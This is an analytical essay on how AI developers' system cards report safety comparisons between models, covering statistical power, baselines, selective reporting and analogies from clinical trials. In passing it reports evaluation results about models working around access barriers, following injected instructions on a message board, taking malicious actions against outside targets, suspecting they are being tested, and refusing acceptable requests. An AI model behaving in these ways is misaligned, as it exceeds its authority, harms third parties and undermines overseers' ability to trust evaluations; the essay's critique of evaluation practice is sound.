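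The imbalance was sensible here. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. (Apollo doubts that low rates in its tests reveal much about the model's alignment, because Astra so often said it suspected a test.) The imbalance becomes a problem when a report compares the worst thing each model did, because a model with a hundred times as many runs has far more chances to do something bad.

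A developer can calculate the necessary number of prompts before starting. For two independent samples, a test that should detect a fall from p₀ to p₁ needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

prompts per model. The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real.

| Failure rate, old to new | Relative reduction | Independent prompts per model |
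|---|---|---|
| 30% to 25% | 17% | about 1,250 |
| 3.0% to 1.5% | 50% | about 1,530 |
| 3.0% to 2.5% | 17% | about 16,800 |
| 0.30% to 0.25% | 17% | about 172,000 |

Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example of detecting a difference of three percentage points. That is reasonable for exam-style tests but far too few to detect modest changes in rare failures. OpenAI's 54,218 coding tasks were enough to detect a halving of Sol's severe flags, which requires about 35,000 tasks. Detecting a 20% reduction would have required about 260,000.

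Testing both models on the same prompts can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed to detect a difference in failure rates. Suppose the old model fails on 3.0% of prompts and the new one on 2.5%, and both fail on the same 2.0%. The models then differ on only 1.5% of prompts, and about 4,700 shared prompts are enough, instead of 16,800 separate prompts per model.

### Many comparisons, and significance for regressions only

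A system card can contain dozens of comparisons. At the 5% level, a test of two equally safe models has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference. Over 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance of at least one false improvement is 40%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons the threshold for each is 0.25%. In the coding simulation, Astra's reduction in severe flags would pass easily, because a difference that large would occur about once in 4,000 tries if the models were equally safe. GPT-6 Sol's 36% would fail, because chance would produce it about 2% of the time.

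The number of comparisons grows quickly when a card covers several models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered method to any number of models. The paper compares six open models, which make 15 pairs, on 1,497 shared questions, and concludes that claims about how models rank hold up only if the analysis properly accounts for both pairing and multiple comparisons.

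Developers also have to apply the same standard to improvements and regressions. On tests with images, OpenAI writes that Astra "generally improved" on GPT-5.6 Sol and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". It gives no significance result for the improvements. In the appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, it describes three more regressions as not significant, including Luna's on self-harm in the tests for users under 18. It reports Luna's gains in the other five categories of that test without saying whether they are significant. If nothing had changed, at least five of the six categories would improve by chance 11% of the time.

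The appendix is only sometimes one-sided. OpenAI writes that both models "improve significantly" on erotic images, and describes the differences in its mental health simulations as not significant in either direction. But it doesn't name the statistical test behind any of these statements. The 2025 GPT-5 card was more balanced because it marked both improvements and regressions as significant.

A developer who tests only the falls in safety scores for statistical significance can report noise as improvement. In 20 comparisons between two equally safe models, about ten scores would rise and ten would fall, and more often than not none of the falls would be significant. The developer could then truthfully report ten improvements and no significant regressions.

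Anthropic's card makes this harder to do because it gives margins of error for both gains and losses. On single prompts with harmful requests and no system prompt, the share of harmless responses fell from 97.09% (± 0.20) for Claude Mythos 5 to 94.67% (± 0.73) for Fable 5.1. If these are 95% margins, the fall is between 1.7 and 3.2 points, well beyond what chance would explain. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of appropriate responses rose from 54% to 60%, each with a margin of 14 points, and Anthropic calls the models' overall performance in that area comparable rather than improved. The card does not give margins everywhere. In its tables for a test of social bias, Anthropic puts the best scores in bold and notes that the bolding ignores the margin of error.

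Margins of error also show that a change described as "not significant" could still be large. In Anthropic's long conversations on child safety, the appropriate response rate without a system prompt was 89% (± 5) for Mythos 5 and 84% (± 6) for Fable 5.1. Anthropic correctly describes the results as within the margin of error of recent models, but the interval for the change runs from an improvement of about 3 points to a decline of about 13, so the test could not rule out a doubling of the failure rate from 11%.

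To support a claim of no regression, a developer has to decide in advance how large a decline would matter, then show that the interval excludes a decline that large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets such limits in advance and also compares two samples from the same model to check that the method finds no difference where none exists. If the limit for child safety were 5 points, Anthropic's test was too small to rule out a larger decline.

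## The comparison model and the missing baseline

Readers can calculate an interval for Anthropic's child-safety result only because Anthropic printed a rate for each model. Google leaves both rates out of the safety tables for Gemini Flash, its line of faster and cheaper models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a card published in September, reports each automated safety result as a difference in percentage points from Gemini 3.7 Flash. On the multilingual test, where lower is better, the difference is +5.4 points. For this result, the summary above the table says that safety in languages other than English "regressed slightly".

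### What a difference of 5.4 points can mean

Whether 5.4 points is slight depends on how often Gemini 3.7 Flash failed. The table below uses three possible baseline failure rates. The last column assumes 500 independent prompts per model, because the card doesn't give the number of prompts.

| Failure rate, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Failure rate, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Relative increase | Margin of error on the difference |
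|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.4% | 270% | ± 2.6 points |
| 10% | 15.4% | 54% | ± 4.1 points |
| 40% | 45.4% | 13.5% | ± 6.1 points |

If the baseline is 2%, the new model fails nearly four times as often as the old one, so "slightly" is the wrong word. If the baseline is 40%, "slightly" is defensible, and chance could explain the whole change. But both models would then break the rules on almost half of the test prompts, which most readers would consider more important than the change.

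All three rows have the same absolute increase, 54 more failures per 1,000 prompts, but the relative increase is 20 times as large in the first row as in the last. The relative increase is more likely to carry over from hard test prompts to everyday use, and readers can't calculate it without a baseline.

Google DeepMind also writes that the model has "low unjustified refusals", its term for over-refusal. "Low" describes a rate, but the table gives only the change, a rise of 1.1 points. The August card for the previous model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), has the same phrase and gives a rise of 0.84 points.

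Capability results are reported more completely than safety results. In the August card, Google DeepMind gives absolute scores on 18 capability benchmarks for the new model and its predecessor, and on most of them for competitors' models too. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of general agent ability, the score rose from 5.4% to 14.9%. The two scores show that the new model completes almost three times as many tasks, which "+9.5 points" alone would not show.

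A difference without a baseline is also easy to misreport. OECD's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, describes Gemini 2.5 Flash as generating "4.1% more unsafe text" than its predecessor. In ordinary English this is a relative increase, which would raise a failure rate of 10% to 10.4%. Google's later cards define such scores as absolute differences. If the 4.1% was also an absolute difference, a 10% rate would have risen to 14.1%, an increase ten times as large. The Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash cards use "pp", for percentage points, which is clearer than the percent signs in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*.

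Google doesn't explain why it omits the rates. It may worry that readers would mistake a failure rate on difficult prompts for the rate in everyday use. OpenAI addresses that risk by printing the rates with a one-sentence warning. Also, a difference measured on difficult prompts is just as unrepresentative of everyday use as the rates are.

The September card offers some reassurance about the regressions. After manually reviewing flagged content, Google DeepMind concluded that the losses were "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious". A false positive is an acceptable response that the grader wrongly flagged, whereas a response that isn't egregious may still break the rules. The card doesn't include a count of each. False positives presumably affect the older model's score too, so they can explain the 5.4 points only if the newer model has more of them. The quoted sentence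 also appears word for word in the August card, where the multilingual score had improved and the main text score had worsened.

Google has used this kind of table since at least Gemini 3 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* follows the same format. This criticism applies to the content-safety tables in the Gemini 3 cards. Google DeepMind's much longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) deals mainly with severe risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

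### Test sets built from the old model's failures

OpenAI reports a rate for each model on its Production Benchmarks, but the choice of prompts tends to favour the newer model. The company centres these tests on cases that its existing models handled badly, so a new model can do better on them without being safer overall.

Suppose that half of the prompts are about drugs and half are about weapons. The old model fails on 40% of the drug prompts and none of the weapons prompts, and the new model does the reverse. Both models fail on 20% of all prompts.

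| Prompts in the test | Old model fails | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 20% | 20% |
| Collected from the old model's failures | 40% | 0% |
| Collected from the new model's failures | 0% | 40% |
| Equal numbers from each model's failures | 20% | 20% |

The old model failed only on prompts about drugs, so a test set built from its failures contains no weapons prompts. The developer could truthfully report that failures fell from 40% to zero.

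Two models from the same company probably share many weaknesses, which would make the distortion smaller. Suppose half of the prompts that trouble the old model also trouble the new one, and an equal number trouble only the new one. Both models still fail on 20% of all prompts, but on the set built from the old model's failures, the old model now fails 40% of the time and the new one 20%, so the developer would report that it had halved the failure rate.

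Two trials in psychiatry suggest how much this kind of selection can matter. *Clozapine for the Treatment-Resistant Schizophrenic* (Kane, Honigfeld and colleagues, 1988) compared clozapine with an older drug, chlorpromazine, in patients whom other older drugs had failed to help. On clozapine, 30% of patients responded, against 4% on chlorpromazine. *Atypical and Conventional Antipsychotic Drugs in Treatment-Naive First-Episode Schizophrenia* (Lieberman, Phillips and colleagues, 2003) compared the same two drugs in previously untreated patients having a first episode. Within a year, 81% of those on clozapine and 79% of those on chlorpromazine reached remission. The trials differed in length and in their definition of success, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who had used the 1988 result to predict how the two drugs would compare in new patients would have been badly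 wrong.

The 1988 trial was good because doctors needed a drug for exactly those patients, and its title identified them. A test built from known failures can be useful in the same way. Real users ran into the problems in OpenAI's production data, so fixing them is worth something even if the overall failure rate stays the same.

OpenAI's warning that these error rates do not represent average traffic is correct, but it covers only how high the rates are. A reader could accept that both rates are unusually high and still assume that the gap between the models reflects a general improvement. OpenAI would also need to explain that the prompts were chosen because earlier models failed on them, so the set may miss new weaknesses.

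OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, which the company says it designed to defeat earlier models, has a similar problem. A rising score shows that old attacks work less well, but people who attack the new model will look for its own weak points, which a fixed set of prompts can't reveal.

Training adds to the problem because a developer with a collection of successful jailbreaks will naturally train the next model on similar ones. That model may then learn to recognise those attacks without becoming harder to attack in other ways. OpenAI partly guards against this, because half of the fixed set comes from the attacking program that it kept out of training. If the model improves as much on those prompts as on the rest, it has probably learned something more general than how to recognise familiar attacks. Separate scores for the two halves would let readers check this.

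If an attacker held out of training found its prompts by attacking an older model, those prompts still target that model's weaknesses. A fairer test would have the attacker start over on each model, with the same time and number of attempts. The fixed set of prompts is better suited to comparing two new models, such as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, because the attacker did not develop it against either.

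For ordinary failures, a developer can fix this with less work by drawing a large random sample of real requests, running both models on all of them, and building the hard set from the failures of either one. In the example above, taking equal numbers of failures from each model correctly shows that neither is safer. Very rare failures would require a much larger sample, which may be why developers prefer to collect them over months of use.

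### Regression to the mean

Choosing prompts by past failures causes a second distortion, which is much easier to correct. Because a model's answers vary, some of the collected failures happened by chance, and the same model will pass some of those prompts on another attempt. In the drug and weapons example, the old model failed on 100% of the prompts when the developer collected them, but the same model fails on only 40% when run again. A developer who used the original record as the baseline could therefore report a 60% reduction in failures for an unchanged model.

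Statisticians call this regression to the mean: a group chosen for extreme measurements will usually be less extreme on a second measurement. It occurs whenever doctors select patients by a single reading. Suppose people's usual systolic blood pressure averages 130 with a standard deviation of 15, and single readings vary around each person's usual level with a standard deviation of 10. If a clinic selects everyone with a reading of 150 or more, their first readings will average about 159. Their next readings will average about 150 even without treatment, so a doctor who gave them all a useless pill would still see an average fall of about nine points.

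A randomised trial solves this with a control group. The untreated patients' readings fall by the same nine points, so the difference between the groups shows only the effect of the drug. The equivalent for a language model is to rerun the old model on the same prompts at the same time as the new one. OpenAI appears to do this. In its published scores, the October version of GPT-5.1 Instant's predecessor passed about 81% of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, which could not happen if its score were a record of past failures.

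Rerunning the old model corrects for luck, which changes the 100% in the example to 40%. The gap between 40% and 0% remains because it comes from which prompts are in the set, so the developer still has to account for selection.

The new model's score can be too good for the same reason. Developers often train several candidates and release one of them. If ten candidates are equally safe and each score has a standard error of about one percentage point, the best score will on average be about 1.5 points better than that model's true score. A developer who chooses a model by its safety score should therefore report its score from a fresh run, preferably with prompts not used to choose the model.

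### The same model against different yardsticks

Even with well-chosen prompts, the result depends on which model the developer compares against and how it sets up both models. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a table of responses to single prompts with harmful requests. The failure rates below are 100% minus the share of harmless responses.

| Model | Configuration | Harmless responses | Failure rate |
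|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No system prompt | 94.67% | 5.33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | No system prompt | 96.34% | 3.66% |
| Claude Fable 5 | No system prompt | 96.94% | 3.06% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | As on claude.ai | 99.53% | 0.47% |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed 74% more often than Fable 5 and 46% more often than Opus 5. Fable 5 is the natural baseline for customers who are upgrading, since it is the previous model in the same line. Opus 5 came out later than Fable 5 and may be the better baseline for customers choosing between the models on sale. Fable 5.1 did worse than both, by 2.3 points against Fable 5 and 1.7 points against Opus 5.

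The comparison between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 depends on the configuration. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, the two models were level. Anthropic could therefore have truthfully described the new model as either as safe as the old one or clearly less safe, depending on which configuration it reported. The gap between the two configurations of Fable 5.1 is 4.9 points, about twice the gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 without a system prompt.

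The last row is the relevant one for someone who uses claude.ai. A company that builds its own product on the model will usually write its own system prompt, and neither configuration describes that product. The result without a system prompt suggests that the new model may depend more on such instructions than its predecessor did, so the company should run its own test before it switches. Anthropic published results for both configurations, so readers can see this difference, which a single average would have hidden.

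Drug companies face similar choices in head-to-head trials, which compare one active drug with another. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 42 reports of such trials of newer antipsychotics, 33 of them from trials sponsored by a drug company. In 90% of the sponsored trials, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug.

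Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions when the sponsors were different. Two drugs cannot each be better than the other for the same patients, so companies paying for trials they expect to win can't be the whole explanation. Heres and colleagues identified several possible sources of bias, including the doses, how quickly doctors raised them, which patients could take part, the statistics, and the wording of the results. A rival drug looks less effective if the dose is too low and causes more side effects if it is too high, so a properly randomised trial can still be unfair.

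Configuration matters in a model test as dose does in a drug trial. A developer could run the comparison model with less reasoning effort, a worse system prompt, or without the safeguards that customers get. Readers of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra can't rule this out. For its test of whether models exceed their authority, the post gave the configuration only for the comparison model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran without production safeguards. If Astra ran with them, part of the improvement would be due to the safeguards. There is no evidence that this happened, but a phrase giving Astra's configuration would have settled the question.

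Developers can make a fair comparison by giving both models the same configuration, which shows what changed in the model itself, or by testing each as customers received it, which shows what changed in the product. Problems arise when a developer mixes the two methods or does not say which it used.

The comparison model can also change from one result to the next in the same card. The safety table for Gemini 3.8 Flash compares it with Gemini 3.7 Flash, but a footnote to the tone score names Gemini 3 Flash. The footnote is probably left over from an earlier card, because it also appears in the August card, where the table's comparison model is Gemini 3.6 Flash. For the manual attacks by specialist teams, Google DeepMind compares the model with Gemini 3.7 Flash on its content policies and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on problems outside them. Each choice may be reasonable, but the meaning of "no worse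 than before" changes with the comparison model.

### Baselines that move between cards

Few customers upgrade with every release, so readers often want to compare a model with one from several releases ago. The obvious method is to add up the changes reported in successive model cards. These are the two most recent sets of changes for Gemini Flash, in percentage points.

| Test | 3.7 Flash against 3.6 Flash | 3.8 Flash against 3.7 Flash |
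|---|---|---|
| Text safety (lower is better) | +1.17 | −0.4 |
| Multilingual safety (lower is better) | −0.48 | +5.4 |
| Image-to-text safety (lower is better) | No change | 0.0 |
| Tone (higher is better) | −0.47 | +0.2 |
| Unjustified refusals (lower is better) | +0.84 | +1.1 |

The columns can't reliably be added to get the total change over two releases, which would be a rise of 4.9 points in multilingual failures and 1.9 in unjustified refusals. Google warns in both cards that it has improved its evaluations and that the results "are not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards. If the September test has harder prompts or a stricter grader, a one-point change on it does not mean the same as a one-point change on the August test.

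Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, dates the two cards less than three weeks apart. Because the warning has the same wording in both, readers can't tell whether the tests changed between those dates or earlier. It also isn't easy to find out how the tests work. The Gemini 3.8 Flash card refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card for its evaluation approach, and that card refers them to the 3.6 Flash card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* likewise refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro card.

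Developers have good reason to revise a test once models pass nearly every prompt in it or its grader turns out to make mistakes. But a revision can look like a safety improvement, even when the developer publishes full rates. Suppose a grader wrongly flags three acceptable responses in every hundred, and the developer fixes the grader between two releases. The published failure rate will fall by about three percentage points even if the two models behave identically.

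The comparison model can also change. GPT-5.1 Instant's predecessor changed between August and October 2025, so anyone comparing a new model with "GPT-5" needs to know which month's version they are using.

Medical researchers faced this problem when they compared new patients with the records of earlier ones instead of with a control group treated at the same time. *Randomized Versus Historical Controls for Clinical Trials* (Sacks, Chalmers and Smith, 1982) examined six therapies that had been studied both ways. The new therapy came out better in 44 of the 56 studies that used old records (79%), but in only 10 of the 50 randomised trials (20%), mainly because patients in the old records had done worse than those in the randomised control groups. A score copied from an old model card is likewise a historical control, so rerunning the old model on the current test is much safer than reusing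 its old score.

Rerunning the evaluation on only the latest predecessor can miss small declines that accumulate across releases. If each of five releases fails one percentage point more often than the one before, the developer can truthfully describe each model as similar to its predecessor in its model card, even though the failure rate rises by five points overall. Statisticians call the equivalent problem in clinical trials biocreep. A drug that is slightly worse than the standard treatment passes a test for being "not unacceptably worse" and becomes the new standard, against which another slightly worse drug is then tested.

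To prevent this, a developer can keep one older model as a fixed comparison and run it on every new version of the test. Google, for example, could run Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash on the September prompts and publish all three rates, as long as the older models remain available. A developer can also set a fixed limit that no release may exceed, regardless of its predecessor's results. Google already has one for child safety, and both cards state that the new model met the "required launch thresholds". Neither card gives the thresholds or the models' scores, so readers can't tell how close either model came to failing.

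## Which results are reported and which are left out

Readers of Google's model cards at least know that the company ran a child-safety test, even though they can't see the scores. If a developer never mentions a test it ran, nobody outside the company knows to ask for the result.

Selective reporting means choosing which results to publish according to how they came out. It can mislead readers even when every published number is correct. Suppose a new model is safer than its predecessor on ten tests and less safe on ten others. A developer that publishes all ten improvements and only two of the declines will seem to have made a much safer model. Larger samples would not fix this, because all twenty differences are real.

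*Bias, Spin, and Misreporting* (Chan, 2008) attributes biased reporting in medicine to two decisions, whether to publish a trial and which analyses and results to include. Outcome switching is a form of the second, in which researchers specify their outcomes in advance, then report different ones without saying so.

### How medical researchers found the missing results

Identifying what a publication omits requires a separate record of what the team planned or measured. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) used the files of two Danish ethics committees, which have to approve trials before they start. It compared the protocols (the written plans) of randomised trials approved in 1994 and 1995 with the journal articles that followed. The comparison covered 102 trials with published articles and a median of 27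 outcomes per trial.

In the median trial, the articles gave too little data on half of the benefit outcomes and 65% of the harm outcomes for other researchers to combine them with results from other trials. Articles were more likely to report an outcome fully if it was statistically significant. For benefits, the odds ratio was 2.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 4.0). If articles fully reported 50% of nonsignificant outcomes, for example, this ratio would mean that they fully reported 71% of significant ones. For harms, the odds ratio was 4.7 (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 12.0), but only 18 trials had usable data.

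Of the 82 trials that named a primary outcome in the protocol or the article, 51 (62%) had a major discrepancy between the two. In 26 trials, the researchers had demoted a planned primary outcome, and in 20 they had left one out. In 11, the article reported a primary outcome that did not appear anywhere in the protocol. None of the articles mentioned these changes.

It's less clear that the researchers made the changes to get better results. The changes favoured significant results in 16 trials and non-significant ones in 14, and in the other 21 the direction was mixed or unknown. Some changes may have had good reasons, such as practical difficulty measuring the outcome or new evidence that the measure was unreliable, but readers can't judge reasons that the researchers don't give. The direction was clearer in a later study of acupuncture trials whose teams had publicly registered their outcomes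 in advance. Won, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?*, found discrepancies in 25 of 64 trials, and 15 of the 25 favoured a significant result.

Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left out any outcomes. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, and the documents showed that all 42 were wrong. A developer's assurance that it has published everything relevant would therefore be weak evidence.

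*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the published literature with an even better record, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. Drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug, fix their methods in advance, and later submit the results, including the raw data. The files therefore include trials that no journal published.

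| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgment | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the published articles, 48 of 51 antidepressant trials (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 51% of all the trials positive. The journals presented 11 trials as positive despite the FDA's judgment. In those trials, the drug had failed on the primary outcome; nine of the articles omitted that result, and two gave more prominence to a better one. The drugs' average effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. In a follow-up on four newer antidepressants, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found that the absolute inflation was about half as large.

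Turner's team could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or the journals had rejected them. There is less doubt about who left a result out of a system card, because the developer is also the publisher.

### Improving the model or improving the report

A language model changes throughout training, whereas a drug normally stays the same throughout a trial. Developers test many versions of a model along the way, and if one does badly, they can change it and test again. OpenAI, for example, now runs alignment tests that can block a model from internal use. Developers also don't publish a protocol before they begin, so there is no public list of planned tests to compare with the finished card.

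Changing a model after a bad result is a legitimate use of testing. If an early version gives harmful answers to 8% of prompts and the retrained version to 3%, the card should report 3%, because people will use the retrained version. Anthropic states that the results in its Fable 5.1 card come from the final version of the model unless it notes otherwise. Selective reporting changes which results readers see without changing the model. In each history in the table below, the developer could publish a failure rate of 3%.

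| What the developer did | What is true of the released model |
|---|---|
| Retrained the model, then tested it on new prompts | It fails on about 3% of prompts of this kind |
| Retrained the model repeatedly on prompts like those in the test | It fails on 3% of familiar prompts and may do worse on others |
| Ran two versions of the test, got 3% and 9%, and dropped the second | Its failure rate depends heavily on the prompts |
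| Found a decline on a different risk and left that test out | It may be safer in one respect and is less safe in another |

An outsider sees the same number each time, and the developer may not see the difference clearly either. A team that drops the test with the 9% result may sincerely believe that the prompts were faulty, and it may be right. But people look harder for faults in a test when they dislike the result.

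A developer can rule out some of these histories by building a test after training ends. OpenAI did this with its test of environmental warnings, so Astra can't have learned to pass that test. In the test, a model working on an office task meets a barrier such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. These results are better evidence than results from a test that OpenAI had used during training. However, a developer could build ten such tests after training and publish only the two with the best results. There is no sign that OpenAI selected its tests this way, but the card doesn't rule it out.

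OpenAI describes another of its tests as "deliberately designed and repeatedly revised" to elicit bad behaviour. A model doing a browsing task finds a message board with instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI doesn't say which model it used when revising the test. If it kept revising until Sol failed often, the test favours Astra for the same reason that a set of prompts collected from Sol's failures does.

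Selection can also happen within one test. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* describes trials in which researchers planned one analysis of an outcome and published another. With a language model, one obvious choice is which reasoning effort to report, meaning how much the model thinks before it answers. In the text on five of its alignment tests, OpenAI quotes results at maximum effort. On factual errors, it highlights Astra's especially large improvement at very low effort. Both choices may be sensible, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI made them before it saw the results.

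The choice of test can determine whether a model appears to have a problem. Astra never attacked the forbidden target in OpenAI's hacking exercise. In a related test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra worked on hard cybersecurity tasks in a simulation that appeared to have internet access by accident. It took malicious actions against outside targets, such as open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and AISI does not yet know how much that affected its actions.

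OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both results, since its own test alone would have suggested that Astra stays within bounds. But the alignment paragraph in the card's overview says that Astra is better at "staying within its authorized scope" and leaves out AISI's result. Readers of the full card can notice that omission, but they couldn't notice a result left out of the card itself.

### Tests that change between cards

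Even without a protocol, readers can check whether the tests in one card reappear in the next. Developers often have good reasons to change their tests, so a missing test doesn't prove selective reporting, but readers should expect an explanation.

OpenAI says it dropped two prompt-injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", from the Astra card because recent models had saturated them, meaning that the models passed nearly every case. A saturated test can't show much further improvement, so it makes sense to put more effort into harder ones. But it can still reveal a decline. If the pass rate fell from 99.5% to 97%, the model would be failing six times as often, and readers would not find out about the change if the developer had retired the test.

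OpenAI now relies on attacks generated by GPT-Red, which it introduced with GPT-5.6, so the published results on these tests cover only a few months. Astra has already saturated one of the tests, scoring 99.99% on attacks in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. If OpenAI retires each test once models pass it, readers will have a recent test with room for improvement but no long record of results on the same test.

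By contrast, the health section of the same card reports all four variants of HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of answers to medical questions. OpenAI believes that HealthBench scores are now close to mostly reflecting noise, and it recommends a newer version called HealthBench Professional. Astra gained 4.2 points over Sol on HealthBench Professional, 3.5 on HealthBench Hard and 1.3 on the original, with no gain on HealthBench Consensus. If OpenAI had reported only the version it recommends, readers would have seen only the largest gain.

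Anthropic replaced the influence operations test in its September card for a different reason. The old set of conversations covered fairly obvious abuses, such as fake accounts and bot networks. The new set also covers requests that look like ordinary work, such as debugging code or sorting posts, where the user's deceptive purpose emerges gradually. The grading is also stricter, because partial help towards a harmful goal now counts as a failure.

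The new test is probably better, and a company trying to flatter its model would be unlikely to choose stricter grading. But scores on it can't be compared with those in older cards. Anthropic's charts of these conversation tests include earlier models, which solves the problem only for recent models.

Anthropic's account of another revised test is a good example of how to report such changes. In this test, an automated attacker tries to make a model help with cyberattacks while its safeguards are on. Anthropic says it removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven, upgraded the model that checks for cheating, and settled on eight runs per model. It then reran the test on four models, including Claude Fable 5, and found the new model about as robust as Fable 5. Elsewhere in the card, in notes under several tables, Anthropic attributes changes in older models' scores to "routine evaluation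 updates" without saying what the updates were.

When a developer replaces a test, it can keep some continuity by running the old and new versions on the same model. OpenAI did something similar after it updated some of its alignment tests in September. The main part of the Astra card still has the original results, and an appendix gives the results on the updated versions. Readers can then see how much of a change in score comes from the change in the test.

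### Corrections after publication

OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores on September 22, 19 days after release. The corrected score on HealthBench Professional is 64.7. The card's change log does not explain the misconfiguration behind the error or give the old values, so a reader without the earlier version cannot tell from it whether the correction raised or lowered the scores, or by how much.

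On September 9, OpenAI revised its card's section on "metagaming", which is when a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. OpenAI removed a plot comparing metrics, saying this was "to reduce confusion". It also added examples of the reasoning it had flagged and explained more clearly what it was measuring. The plot may well have been confusing, but people who first read the card after that date can't judge that for themselves.

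In its September 9 update, OpenAI also added limitations that weakened its claims. One was that a test with no failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. This addition was useful, but anyone who wrote about the card in its first six days did not have it.

A public log is much better than silent editing because readers at least know that something changed and when. OpenAI could make the log more useful by keeping the old versions online and showing each corrected number beside the original.

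### Outcomes that offset each other

A drug trial that reports only benefits is of little use to patients, because the drug may also cause harm. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) updates the CONSORT group's separate guideline on reporting harms. It recommends that researchers define outcomes for both benefits and harms in advance, and report both in the results. If they report an unplanned outcome, they should explain how they identified and selected it. The guideline also advises against calling a treatment "safe", since readers may take this to mean that it causes no harm.

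Over-refusal is the most familiar side effect of safety training in language models. Anthropic reports it alongside harmful responses in the Fable 5.1 card, using single prompts on the same 16 subjects in the same seven languages. The rates are for models set up as they are on claude.ai.

| Model | Harmful responses to harmful requests | Refusals of acceptable requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.47% | 0.34% |
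| Claude Fable 5 | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.46% | 0.47% |

These figures support the claim that Sonnet 5 gives 45% fewer harmful responses than Opus 5, but that claim omits that Sonnet 5 refuses acceptable requests more than three times as often. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests and 100,000 acceptable ones on sensitive subjects, and the test rates apply. Switching from Opus 5 to Sonnet 5 would prevent about seven harmful responses and cause about 1,070 additional refusals. Most people would accept those refusals if the seven responses were instructions for a weapon, but many would not if they were slightly too detailed answers about drugs.

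Leaving out over-refusal can also hide an improvement. Fable 5.1 refuses acceptable requests about 40% less often than Fable 5, but a report covering only harmful responses would show no progress because the two models are level on that measure.

Even these two columns omit some of what a user would experience as a refusal. Anthropic ran the tests without its production safeguards, which include classifiers, separate programs that block some cybersecurity requests. It acknowledges that the classifiers will block some harmless work, and reports that Fable 5.1's block less defensive coding than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. A programmer could therefore be refused far more often than 0.34% of the time.

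OpenAI claims a "Pareto improvement" for Astra, which means the model does better on at least one of the two measures and no worse on the other. This is the right kind of claim, because a model can't achieve it just by refusing more. But OpenAI supports the claim with a chart and gives no rates in the text.

Tests of agents need a similar second measure. In OpenAI's test of Auto-review, Astra passes if it looks for a safer way to do the task after the reviewer blocks an action, or if it stops. A model that stopped every time would get a perfect score, and OpenAI doesn't report in its text how often Astra did each. For the hacking exercise, OpenAI does report that Astra solved 1.3% of the assigned problems, so readers know it did the work at least sometimes.

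Improvements can also make other results harder to trust. The Astra card reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, but also that monitorability fell substantially. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour, for example from the model's written reasoning.

### Late and missing reports

A developer can also withhold every result temporarily by releasing a model before its model card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until April, about three weeks later. Google said the March version was an experimental release, but people were already using it during those weeks without a card to check Google's safety claims against.

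Publication can be much faster in 2026. OpenAI published the Astra card on the day it released the model. Its employees had already been using Astra internally before outsiders could see any of the results.

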